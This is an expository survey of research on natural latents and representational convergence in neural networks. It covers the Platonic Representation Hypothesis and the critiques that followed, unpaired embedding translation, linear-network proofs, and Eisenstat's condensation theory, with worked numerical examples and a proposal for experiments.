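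The method should work best on data that fall into distinct groups. If three variables follow a joint normal distribution, they pass exactly only if they are all independent or all perfectly correlated. Many real measurements are close to normal, so a search over single columns could miss a shared cause that would be obvious from larger batches. But grouping the columns makes the search much longer, and a dataset with 100 columns already has 161,700 possible sets of three single columns.

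There appear to be no published results from such a search. A search would be a useful test of how common natural latents are, particularly if someone chose the datasets and permitted error in advance. If ordinary datasets contained almost no such triples, even after sensible grouping, the theory would apply to less of the world than its proponents hope. Researchers who found many could then ask whether people have names for the shared quantities.

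### Should anyone test it on language models?

Language models are an obvious place to test the hypothesis because they are widely available and researchers can inspect every calculation inside them. But in the 2025 discussion of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth wrote that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to them was "probably very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and intelligence. He and Lorell planned to work out the core of a theory of agency before making it practical.

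The comment gives no detailed reasons, but one good reason for caution is that a language model's observables are words. A latent that explains why two halves of a document resemble each other may be the document's topic, author or style rather than anything in the world it describes. An experimenter who found no natural latent for "tree" in a model's text might just have chosen the wrong observables.

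Still, the paper ends with the hope that others will build on its results "both theoretically and empirically", and it cites the similarity of trained networks as evidence that minds converge. If such similarities support the hypothesis, well-designed measurements of networks should be able to provide evidence against it. According to the 2021 announcement, a wide variety of learners should also share abstractions. Leaving out language models would exclude the systems that alignment researchers most want to understand.

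The comment is therefore better read as a warning against careless experiments than against all experiments. An example of a good experiment would make the warning more useful to outsiders. One reader of the paper asked whether the authors had tried to turn the proof into a working program that translates between two models. The discussion that followed dealt only with the reader's other question, about how many observables the theorem needs.

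## Similar representations in trained neural networks

Wentworth and Lorell cite similarities between trained networks mostly from studies with other aims, such as reusing one network's parts in another or relating networks to brains. This evidence is far more plentiful than evidence from tests designed for the hypothesis, but these studies did not test for natural latents.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

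*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim of this kind. It proposes that neural networks trained with different goals, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same event, and a network trained on either should gradually learn to represent the event itself.

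Huh and colleagues do not cite Wentworth. They relate their idea to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth, and to earlier work on whether all good networks represent the world in the same way. The two groups therefore seem to have reached similar claims independently, which is mildly encouraging.

Wentworth's claim is about small summaries and which information a learner can discard, whereas Huh and colleagues expect representations to capture more and more information about the world as networks grow. If they are right, large networks could have similar representations because they each keep nearly all of that information.

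### Counting shared neighbours

In this research, a representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a network computes from an input. Researchers can't compare two networks' vectors number by number, because the lists may have different lengths and their order is arbitrary. They can compare which inputs each network places close together. Huh and colleagues' main measure works as follows:

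1. Give one network a set of photographs and the other network their captions.
2. For each photograph, find the k other photographs with the most similar vectors.
3. Do the same for its caption among the other captions.
4. Count how many of the k neighbours are the same items, divide by k, and average over the whole set.

Here is a made-up example with five items and k = 2:

| Item | Nearest photographs | Nearest captions | Shared |
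|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | cat, wolf | cat, sofa | 1 of 2 |
| Wolf | husky, forest | forest, cat | 1 of 2 |
| Cat | husky, sofa | husky, sofa | 2 of 2 |
| Sofa | cat, husky | husky, cat | 2 of 2 |
| Forest | wolf, husky | wolf, cat | 1 of 2 |

The vision network puts the husky near the wolf because they look alike, while the language network puts it near things found in a home. The score is 7/10, or 0.7, which is only 0.2 above the k/(n − 1) = 0.5 that two unrelated networks would score on average with five items.

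Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs of places, with k = 10. Networks that did well on more of 19 other image tasks were also more similar to each other. However, the sample has limited variety, since 60 of the 78 belong to one family (ResNets) and learned by contrasting pairs of images. Many of these 60 learned from synthetic images, so they may both do worse on real photographs and organize them differently. This makes it hard to separate the effect of competence from that of similar training data.

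In a more surprising comparison, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia to compare three families of language models with five types of vision model. For each pair of models, they scored the similarity of representations for every combination of layers and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of the vision models. Similarity was higher for CLIP, a vision model that learns from captions, and longer captions also increased it.

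The highest scores were about 0.16, so the models shared on average about 1.6 of 10 neighbours. Chance would give a score of about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

They also report that they first tried another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), and found only a very weak trend. They had a reason to switch, since CKA is affected by how close together a network places unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. But they chose the nearest-neighbour measure after seeing CKA's weaker result, which makes later checks more important.

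### What happens with 15 million pictures

With 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1% of the collection, and they may not be very near. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a caption about a lighthouse on the Dutch island of Schiermonnikoog. In the small collection, the language model's nearest captions include one about a street in Vienna. In a collection of a million, the nearest captions are about the same island or other lighthouses.

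So Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger collections. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) gives these scores for one vision model, DINOv2, and one language model, OpenLLaMA:

| Collection | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 10 | Chance, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 items | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.01 |
| 15 million items | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.0000007 |

In the large collection, the models share one of their ten neighbours for only about one item in twelve. As the collection grows to a million items, agreement between vision and language models at k = 1 falls by a factor of about 50, while two language models, or two vision models, keep at least half of their agreement. The harder task is therefore not the only reason for the drop.

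However, the last column shows that agreement is 14 times chance in the small collection and about 12,000 times chance in the large one, so the models clearly still have something in common. Some of this agreement is spurious, because most of the remaining matches were near-duplicate pictures that the researchers had failed to remove. When they instead set k to 1% of the collection, agreement stayed about the same as the collection grew. The models agree about broad categories, but much less about which two cars are most alike. For example, a vision model may match a car with one in the same pose, while a language model may match it with one of the same make.

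The trend with capability was also fragile. It disappeared with a million items and k = 10, but returned when k was 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues then tested 55 language models with the original small collection. When capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the 2024 models predicted the newer models' agreement with vision models less accurately than guessing the newer models' average. The trend partly continued on two older measures of language ability.

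Poor captions don't explain the whole gap. When the researchers had a language model write longer descriptions of each picture, agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, they also ranked all pairs of pictures by distance in each model and correlated the rankings. The agreement between a vision model and a language model was only 51–58% of that between two vision models. Within a single category it was 77–85%, which doesn't fit well with the idea that only coarse structure is shared.

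### Better baselines and other measures

Two networks can also look similar by accident. CKA compares the two networks' complete tables of similarities between inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1. For unrelated random vectors of d numbers, the usual version of CKA gives about d/(n + d) on n inputs. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 for vectors of 256 numbers and 0.8 for vectors of 4,096. The effect is smaller for real vectors, which are less spread out than random ones, but greater width still inflates the score. Taking the best score across layer pairs also favors deeper networks, because they have more pairs that could score high by chance.

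Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They repeatedly shuffled the captions so that each photograph had the wrong one, and reran the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. They then rescaled the original scores so that any score no higher than the top of the shuffled range became 0 and a perfect score stayed at 1. They applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia items as in the original study.

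The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when measured with CKA, but stayed near 0.85 when measured with nearest neighbours. So Huh and colleagues' measure holds up better than the way they chose it might suggest. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them or on the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

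*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) argues that this conclusion mixes up two questions: whether a measure is local or global, and whether it depends on exact distances. Nearest-neighbour comparisons are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, it finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items into one tree, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. This agreement also survived the correction for chance and generally rose with capability.

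They then required the networks to agree on distances as well. Each shared link counted for

exp(−|log(D₁/D₂)| / τ),

where D₁ and D₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two networks and a smaller τ is stricter. As τ fell, agreement weakened and the trend with capability flattened, both locally and globally. But the stricter settings ask a lot. If two lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 at τ = 1 and less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01, which You and colleagues call moderate. The result rules out near-identical distances, but networks could still agree roughly on them.

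These corrections do not solve the problem of collection size, because ten neighbours among 1,024 items are only loosely "local". On current evidence, vision and language models group things in roughly the same way, but differ in the exact distances between them and in which ones are closest neighbours.

### Translation without a dictionary

For alignment, being able to convert one network's representation into another's matters more than how similar the two look. Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and Morris (2025) tested such conversion in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, using text embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a passage. They built a translator between embedding models without ever showing it the same passage's vectors from both models.

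The translator learns from two separate sets of vectors, one from each model, and maps both into a common space and out again. Translated vectors must be hard to distinguish from the target model's real ones, translating a vector there and back must return it to its starting point, and passages whose vectors were close together must stay close. In the best cases, translated vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the correct ones (1 means the same direction), and the method matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors to their counterparts without error.

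This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, and it partly answers the 2023 reviewers' objection about encoding. For these models, the conversion is feasible and can be found from the shapes of the two sets of vectors alone. However, the models all learned from human text, and both sets came from the same kind of text. Koepke and colleagues count unpaired translation among several results that were obtained in restricted settings and do not scale to real data combining text and images.

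Translating a whole vector also doesn't show that the models share individual concepts. One network can store "animal" and "indoors" in two separate numbers, while another stores their sum and difference. The geometry is the same up to a rotation and a change of scale, but no single number in the second network represents "animal".

Studies of individual features address this more directly. Huh and colleagues cite work on "Rosetta Neurons", single units that respond to the same visual patterns in a range of vision models. Such units seem to be rare in language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared five networks that differed only in their random starting points, and found that 1–5% of neurons responded consistently to the same text in the other networks.

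A concept may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each vector with a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) showed that the dictionary depends on the autoencoder's random starting point. In one case, autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on the same language model shared only about 30% of them. Two models' dictionaries may therefore differ because of the autoencoders rather than the models, and a feature's absence from one dictionary doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. This makes it hard to use sparse autoencoders to test Wentworth's idea that concepts form a discrete set.

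### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks at once than for a single task, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. The last two reasons partly answer Steiner's objection about lazy learners, but only if the best solution is unique and training can reach it.

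They also prove a result for an idealized world. A contrastive learner, which learns to tell inputs that occur close together from random pairs, ends up with vectors f for which

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + a constant.

The logarithm is large when a and b occur together more often than they would by chance. For example, if sea and sand appear together four times as often as chance, the logarithm is 2 bits. If each kind of scene has exactly one photograph and one caption, the captions occur together as often as the photographs, so vision and language learners arrive at the same similarities.

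The argument depends mainly on the one-to-one assumption. This assumption also makes the underlying event an exact natural latent over the photograph and the caption, but a trivial one, because either observable reveals the event completely. The caption therefore re-encodes everything in the photograph without summarizing it. Real captions leave out most of a picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the information two inputs share may limit how far their representations can agree.

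*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis similarly, as one hidden space from which a separate function generates each kind of data. This makes the claim more precise, but the hidden space is still an assumption. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across kinds of data but finds the proposed endpoint unclear, because a probability distribution over events is not a representation and so representations can't converge to it.

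#### A proof for linear networks

Ziyin and Chuang (2025) went further in *Proof of a Perfect Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They considered two deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. The networks have different widths and depths and receive differently transformed versions of the same data. After training by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of taking many small steps based on random samples, every layer of one network represents the data the same way as every layer of the other, up to a rotation.

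This is surprising because most of the best solutions don't have this property. A small example shows why training might select one that does. Two networks learn to output two unrelated quantities of equal spread, but the second network receives the first quantity in units that make its values ten times larger. A hidden layer can stretch either quantity by any amount, since the output layer can undo this. The random steps in training push both networks towards hidden layers where the two quantities have equal spread, because the gradients fluctuate least there. The hidden layers then match, apart from their overall scale.

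Ziyin and Chuang's proof suggests at least six ways for the match to fail. One is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. In the example, if this penalty dominates, the second network's hidden layer gives the first quantity about 3.2 times the spread of the second, while the first network still gives both the same spread. No rotation can remove this difference. The theorem shows that convergence can happen for a simple mechanical reason, but it does not predict how similar two real networks will be, because modern networks are nonlinear and often trained with weight decay.

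#### World-models that predict almost the same things

Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, asks what similar predictions imply about internal structure. A transducer is a machine with hidden states that takes in actions and outputs observations. One example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on while the action is "continue" and pauses when it is "stay". Two states are enough, but a four-state machine can behave identically. Merging the four states in pairs gives the two-state machine, so the larger machine contains the smaller one's structure.

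Such a reduction doesn't always lead to a single smallest machine. Cifuentes proves that some simple behaviours have ordinary transducers so different in structure that no approximate map connects them. Quine's difficulty therefore arises here too, even if we allow small errors.

He gets positive results for two restricted types of transducer. In a linear transducer, the states are vectors and the "probabilities" inside the machine may be negative. If a finite-dimensional linear transducer can produce a behaviour, and a second behaviour differs from it by a small enough amount ε, then the structure of any smallest linear transducer for the second behaviour maps onto that of the smallest one for the first, with an error of at most Γε. A similar result holds, under some extra conditions, for predictive transducers, in which the current state, action and output determine the next state.

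Natural latents have no such guarantee when two agents' predictions are only nearly equal in KL divergence, so this is an advance on that problem. But Γ depends on the behaviour, and an engineer can't work out from the theorem alone how close two networks' predictions must be. The theorem also compares the smallest machines, while a trained network may contain a larger one or none. Researchers have found structures like those of predictive transducers inside networks. Cifuentes suspects that networks tend towards the linear kind but knows of no experiment that has found it.

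### Similar geometry is not a natural latent

None of the similarity scores measures mediation or redundancy. Suppose two vision networks copy every pixel. They give each image the same neighbours, so they score 1, but the copy fails the redundancy condition because it can't be recovered from half the picture. Now suppose two networks each record whether a scene is hot or cold in one small number, alongside hundreds of larger numbers about unrelated details. The larger numbers determine which scenes are neighbours, so the score is close to chance even if "hot or cold" is a natural latent that both networks contain.

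A better study would divide each photograph into a left half, X1, and a right half, X2. It would take a feature from one network, such as how "indoors" a scene is, and round it to a few values. Two measurements would follow:

- Redundancy: train a program to predict the feature from one half alone. Its average penalty in bits on new photographs is an upper limit on the redundancy error for that half.
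- Mediation: train an image model to predict the right half from another network's representation, and then from that representation together with the left half. The number of bits that the left half saves is an estimate of the mediation error.

If all these errors are small, the second network's representation must determine the first network's feature. That inequality always holds, so the study would test whether the errors are small for features that trained networks use. The researchers would need to choose the representation carefully, because a detailed vector computed from the whole photograph can make the two halves *more* dependent, as the exact total of heads did for Carol's two batches of coin flips.

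### The world, or the people who recorded it

Current networks learn mostly from data that people made. Photographers put dogs in the centre of the frame and writers mention what interests them, so two networks could develop similar representations because both learned from human choices. The standard test has the same problem, since people also chose its Wikipedia pictures and wrote the captions. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often set out to build systems that reason like humans, and that they all use similar hardware.

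Labels can have a direct effect as well. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study what they call "abstraction" in a single network, which is whether a concept has the same direction in different contexts. For example, the difference between a square and a circle may point the same way for red shapes as for blue ones. In a simple linear network, the cosine similarity between the two directions at the end of training is

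α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)),

where νₓ and ν_y measure how strongly colour and shape are entangled in the inputs and in the targets. If both are 0.25, α is 0.6. If people supply separate yes-or-no labels for shape and colour, ν_y is 0 and α is 1, however entangled the inputs are. A clean concept can therefore come entirely from the labels. In networks with a common nonlinearity, ReLU, the targets matter less and the inputs more.

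Some evidence on the other side comes from Huh and colleagues, who counted how often pairs of colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs and built a map of colours from these counts alone. The map roughly matched both one built from language models' vectors for colour words and a standard map of human colour perception. The physics of light and surfaces probably explains some of this match, though people took the photographs, so their choices may also have affected the counts.

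Shared data also makes it harder to tell what a representation is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If most dogs in the training photographs stand on grass, a network's "dog" feature might represent dogs, or it might represent anything that is either a dog-like shape or an animal on a lawn. A second network trained on the same photographs could be ambiguous in the same way. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariance can't resolve such ambiguities, and recommends looking at how a system uses its representations in tasks.

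A simulation could separate the influence of the world from that of the recorder. Researchers would build two simulated worlds with different physical regularities and two automatic recorders, one that mostly films large objects and one that mostly films fast ones. They would train several networks on each of the four combinations of world and recorder, then compare all the networks' representations of the same new scenes. If networks trained on the same world have similar representations even when their recorders differ, that supports the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the representations are similar mainly when the recorders match, the shared-data objection is right. Training some networks on a different kind of sensor data, such as sonar instead of video, would make the test harder to pass.

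Shared human data could still help alignment, because an AI that learns from human writing may pick up human concepts even if they aren't natural abstractions. But this would give no reason to expect the same concepts in a system that learned mainly from simulations or its own experience.

### Networks that predict different things

The translatability theorem also requires two agents to make the same predictions about the same observables. The studies that compare vision with language don't meet this condition, because a language model assigns probabilities to words, while DINOv2 produces vectors for images and assigns no probabilities. The theorem would not apply even if the similarity score were perfect.

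Two language models are a better choice, because both can give probabilities to the same text. But they agree only roughly, and a small average difference can hide a large disagreement about rare cases. Researchers could choose a simple property that either half of a document usually reveals, such as whether the document describes a real or an invented event. They would have both models predict the property from each half and record the largest difference between the probabilities the models give to the same outcome. They would then fit a translator between the models' internal vectors on ordinary documents, and test it on documents where the predictions agree and on documents where they diverge. If the guarantee is useful in practice, translation should work well where the predictions agree and get gradually worse as they diverge. If the translator failed where the models fully agreed, that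 would suggest an encoding problem, or that the property is not a natural latent for one of the models.

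## Use of the ideas by other researchers

Most researchers who compare neural networks don't use natural latents. The people who use Wentworth and Lorell's theory mostly post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and many have worked on the theorems themselves. Their contributions include the 2023 reviewers' proofs, Gillen and Harwood's refutation of the resampling lemma, and the smaller constants for Lorell's Lean theorem. This work made the theory more reliable but didn't apply it to anything else.

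Other researchers have built their own theories. The most developed is condensation, which the alignment researcher Sam Eisenstat set out in *Condensation: a theory of concepts* for ODYSSEY, an alignment conference in August 2025.

### Sorting information by what it is about

A natural latent is a single variable that captures what several observables share. Eisenstat instead asks how to divide *all* the information in a set of observables into useful pieces.

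*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) compares this to running an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and the answers are in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The goal is to minimize the amount of text the clerk fetches, no matter how much is stored. A notebook on differential equations should have tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, because if each subject's notebook had its own copy of the material, the clerk would have to fetch it twice for a visitor who asked about both.

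Ordinary compression aims to make the whole file as small as possible, and answering even one question usually requires unpacking all of it. With condensation, a typical question needs only a small part of the stored information, an advantage Demski (2026) calls "local relevance" in *Condensation and relevance*.

In the mathematical version, the questions are observables X1, …, Xn and the notebooks are latents. Each latent contributes to a set A of observables, which Kirchner (2026) calls its scope in *Elementary condensation*. Latents with the same scope count as one latent, Y_A. The latents whose scopes include an observable must together determine it exactly.

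For any set B of observables, the "conditioned score" is

S(B) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents whose scopes contain A and more),

where the sum covers every scope A that overlaps B. The conditioning is there because the clerk always fetches the latents with larger scopes too, and can use them to read the smaller ones. The score is never below H(X_B), the entropy of the observables in B, because the fetched latents have to contain at least that much information. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every B.

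Kirchner gives an example with three words. A fair coin picks the topic, animals or tools, and each word is then chosen at random from "cat" and "dog" for animals or "hammer" and "saw" for tools. The words contain 4 bits in total, one for the topic and one for the choice of each word. The table shows how many bits four kinds of question require under each of three models.

| Question | Entropy | No topic latent | Topic latent for all three words | Topic latent for words 2 and 3 only |
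|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Word 1 and one other | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The model with a topic latent for all three words is perfect. In the other models, at least one word's latent has to include its own copy of the topic, so answering some questions requires more than one copy. Putting all 4 bits into a single latent wouldn't help either, because answering a question about one word would then require 4 bits instead of 2.

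*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) gives a richer example with 36 points on a plane, in four clusters that form two groups. One possible model generates each point from all the earlier ones. This is efficient for a question about the first point, but a question about the last requires the whole sequence. Another model generates all 36 points from a single random vector, and scores well only on questions about all of them together.

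A model scores well on most questions if it has separate latents for the group centres, the cluster centres, the clusters' common shape and each point's noise. It isn't perfect, because a single point gives only a rough estimate of its cluster's centre.

### What two good models have in common

Eisenstat proved that a condensation is perfect exactly when two conditions hold. First, each latent can be worked out from any one observable in its scope, which is redundancy applied separately to each scope. Second, each latent depends directly only on latents whose scopes contain its own.

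His correspondence theorem applies to two perfect condensations of the same observables. For any set A, each model's bundle of all latents whose scopes include the whole of A determines the other model's bundle.

The theorem compares bundles of latents because single latents need not match. Suppose words 1 and 2 are also printed in the same colour, red or blue, while word 3 is always black. Alice has a topic latent for all three words and a colour latent for words 1 and 2. Bob has the same topic latent, but his latent for words 1 and 2 records only whether the pair (topic, colour) is one of (animals, red) and (tools, blue). Bob's second latent gives no information about the colour by itself, but it determines the colour when combined with the topic.

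With three observables, the proof for perfect condensations takes four steps:

1. Alice's bundle for {1, 2} can be worked out from X1 alone or from X2 alone, because every latent in it has both observables in its scope.
2. Bob's bundle for {1} determines X1, and his bundle for {2} determines X2. By the second condition, these two bundles are independent once his bundle for {1, 2} is known, so that bundle is a mediator between X1 and X2.
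3. A mediator determines a redund, so Bob's bundle for {1, 2} determines Alice's.
4. Alice's bundle for {1, 2, 3} is part of her bundle for {1, 2}, so Bob's bundle for {1, 2} determines it. X3 also determines it, and so does Bob's bundle for {3}. Those two bundles of his are independent given his bundle for {1, 2, 3}, which must therefore determine Alice's.

The same steps with the names swapped prove the other direction, so in the exact case the correspondence theorem follows from repeated use of the central inequality for natural latents. The argument assumes only redundancy on Alice's side, and only the independence structure and the ability to reconstruct the observables on Bob's. Alice therefore gets a one-way guarantee even if Bob's model isn't perfect, as she does with a natural latent.

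In real models, some information leaks into latents with neighbouring scopes. Eisenstat's general theorem deals with this by comparing a bundle in one model with a slightly larger collection of latents in the other. The bound on the remaining uncertainty grows with how poorly the observables reveal the first model's latents and how far the second model departs from the required independence.

### Converting one theory into the other

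Gillen and Chiang proved that a natural latent always gives a simple condensation. Let Λ be a natural latent with mediation and redundancy errors of at most ε. Use Λ as the latent for all the observables and each Xi as its own private latent, and leave every other scope empty. The score for a set B is then

H(Λ) + Σ H(Xi | Λ) ≤ H(Λ) + H(X_B | Λ) + ε = H(X_B) + H(Λ | X_B) + ε ≤ H(X_B) + 2ε.

The first step uses mediation and the last uses redundancy. The state of the gas therefore gives a condensation of two batches of 25 thermometer readings that is within about a millionth of a bit of perfect.

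Getting a natural latent from a condensation is harder than the reverse. For any group of observables in a good condensation, the latents that contribute to more than one of them together form a natural latent of the weaker kind, which can still be recovered when any one observable is missing. It can be recovered from each observable alone only if almost everything that some of the observables share is shared by all of them.

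In the coloured-words example, the topic can be worked out from any of the three words, but it isn't a mediator because words 1 and 2 also share a colour. The topic and colour together are a mediator, but word 3 doesn't reveal the colour. The three words therefore have no exact natural latent, but they do have a perfect condensation with two shared concepts, topic and colour. Condensation's main advantage is that it can represent several overlapping concepts at once, whereas a natural latent has to be recoverable from every observable in the chosen set.

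Condensation also partly divides shared information into separate concepts, which the uniqueness of natural latents doesn't do. But it separates concepts only by scope. Every patch of a spinning gear reveals both its speed and its temperature, so the two have the same scope and end up in one latent. To separate them, we would have to include other observables, such as patches of a metal housing that has the same temperature but doesn't spin. So the resulting concepts depend on what the two agents agree to observe.

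### A parallel theory

Eisenstat knew of Wentworth's work, since he notes in his paper that the two theories have similar motivations. But his mathematics starts from the effort needed to retrieve information, and according to Gillen and Chiang, nobody had worked through the mathematical similarities before they did in March 2026. Condensation can reasonably be called a parallel theory rather than an extension of natural latents, though it is unclear how much Wentworth's ideas influenced it. One reader of Demski's post commented that the notebooks sound very much like the version of natural latents based on computer programs.

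Eisenstat and Wentworth also disagree about what shared concepts mean. Demski reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests that the world has one correct description. Eisenstat prefers to say that agents can share concepts without those concepts being universally correct. Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this preference, since it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents, up to relabelling.

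### Where condensation runs into trouble

Some data have no good condensation. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin tosses, and let X3 record whether they came up the same. Any two of these variables are independent, so a latent with two of them in its scope can be determined from each one alone only if it is constant. If each variable has its own private latent, a question about all three requires 3 bits, although their joint entropy is only 2 bits because any two determine the third. Putting both bits in one shared latent reduces this to 2 bits, but a question about a single variable then requires 2 bits instead of 1.

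Demski also has doubts about the assumptions. The theory ignores how much computation the clerk needs, and its retrieval rule is artificial. If a master notebook could tell the clerk which others to fetch, the most efficient arrangement would be one compressed answer for each possible question, with no shared concepts. Sharing would become worthwhile again if the theory also counted the space needed for storage. He suspects that a theory that counted both retrieval and storage would be more realistic, but nobody has worked it out.

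Another problem is that perfect condensation requires every latent to be recoverable from a single observable. For example, one roll of a die gives little information about its bias. *Research directions in condensation*, a 2026 research agenda, relaxes this requirement. In an "almost perfect" condensation, any set of more than k observables from a latent's scope nearly determines the latent. The agenda also limits the number of latents and requires the independence conditions to hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell had to group die rolls into two large batches by hand, but here any sufficiently large set of rolls is enough.

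The latents of two almost perfect condensations should match one to one if any two scopes in each model also differ by more than k observables. Without that separation, a small set of latents in one model should still determine each latent in the other. The agenda presents both results as provable but does not fully state or prove them.

Sometimes no value of k works, because k has to meet two requirements. Suppose 1,000 measured points lie on a tree, and 600 of them are on one large limb. Those 600 points may not reveal the tree's overall shape, so k has to be at least 600. But the scopes of "tree" and "limb" differ by only 400 points, so k has to be below 400 to keep the two concepts separate. Concepts of similar size that overlap heavily are common in ordinary scenes, and the agenda lists them as an open problem.

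A random walk, a value that moves randomly up or down one step at a time, causes a different difficulty. Alice can summarize it by its position at a few moments, and Bob can choose slightly different moments. Both models have exactly the right independence structure, but it takes a few of Bob's latents to roughly determine each of Alice's, so the latents don't match one to one. This is a problem for Wentworth's idea that natural abstractions are discrete, because there are many nearly identical ways to summarize the walk and no reason to prefer one.

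### Scoring the features of language models

Kirchner tried to use the condensation score on real networks. He took 50,000 short passages from each of several datasets and extracted candidate concepts from the networks' internal vectors using sparse autoencoders, principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the directions of greatest variation) and, as a control, random directions. He turned each candidate into a yes-or-no concept and defined its scope as the word positions it shared information with. The score measured how many bits these concepts saved compared with storing every word separately.

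The first dataset contained seven planted concepts, each "yes" 15% of the time. The sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the saving that the true concepts would give. It also did best when its features were set to fire 15% of the time, although the method had not been given that figure. On the openings of children's stories, the autoencoder again did better than PCA, and PCA did better than random directions. The autoencoder's top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a".

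PCA scored best in a third comparison, where the shared information was which of 50 words came first. Each of the autoencoder's features picked out one word, such as "gym" or "pen". Four such features carry about 0.6 of a bit, out of the 5.6 bits needed to identify the word. Each of PCA's features covered about a fifth of the words, and four of those can carry up to 2.9 bits. So which method scores higher can depend on how well each one's features suit the data.

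On random passages of web text, all the methods came within about 0.1 bits of storing the words separately. Kirchner thinks ordinary text may still have shared concepts, because the words at fixed positions in a random passage may be the wrong observables. He suggests using phrases or clauses instead.

His experiments test a way of scoring features, not whether minds converge. He acknowledges that he did not check the correspondence theorem, which would require comparing two good sets of concepts found separately. For this, he proposes training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points. Paulo and Belrose found that such autoencoders learn different features. This wouldn't by itself refute the theorem, which compares bundles and applies only to models that score well.

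### Factored spaces and Dovetail

*Factored space models* (2024), by Scott Garrabrant, Matthias Georg Mayer and colleagues, is about how variables at different levels of detail can fit into one causal model. A factored space describes every possible state of a system as a combination of separate choices, called factors. A variable's "history" is the set of factors it depends on. The histories of two variables share no factors exactly when the variables are independent for every way of assigning probabilities to the factors.

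The earlier example with the numbers 1 to 4 has three factors. One coin toss chooses the low or high block, and two more choose X1 and X2 within it. In the usual causal graph, arrows run from the block's label to both numbers. But X1 determines the label, so the label and X2 are independent once X1 is known, and the arrows don't imply this. In a factored space, this independence follows directly, because once X1 is known the label no longer depends on any factor and its history is empty.

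That independence is the redundancy condition, which makes factored spaces a promising language for natural latents. However, this does not amount to an application of the theorems. The clearest link between the two projects is the people involved, since the paper's six authors include Eisenstat and Leon Lang, one of the 2023 reviewers.

The Dovetail research group has a looser connection to these ideas. Its page *Convergence of abstractions* lists an algorithmic theory of abstractions as a research direction. People tend to share concepts like "cat" and "pain", but disagree about whether some colours are blue or green and how "freedom" applies in a given case. The group wants to know when such differences are mistakes and when they reflect different goals. It presents Wentworth's work as one agenda with the same purpose and refers readers to the 2023 review. The page contains no definitions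 or theorems, so it is evidence that Wentworth's ideas helped motivate the group, but not that the group has used natural latents.

### Forum posts, papers and people

Citation counts are a poor measure of interest in this work, because academic indexes rarely cover forum posts. The list of links to Demski's exposition gives some idea of forum activity. By 17 June 2026 it contained 13 posts and one comment, and two of the posts were versions of the same survey. Three of the posts were mainly about condensation: Demski's follow-up, Kirchner's experiments, and the comparison by Gillen and Chiang. The comparison proves theorems about natural latents, while Kirchner mentions the natural abstraction hypothesis only as a similar idea.

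The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that 1–10 people work full-time in the field and names Wentworth, Lorell, Eisenstat and Paul Colognese. The same few people also appear in several roles. Gillen helped refute the resampling lemma, co-wrote the comparison with condensation and commented on the condensation agenda, so these contributions are not independent signs of wider interest.

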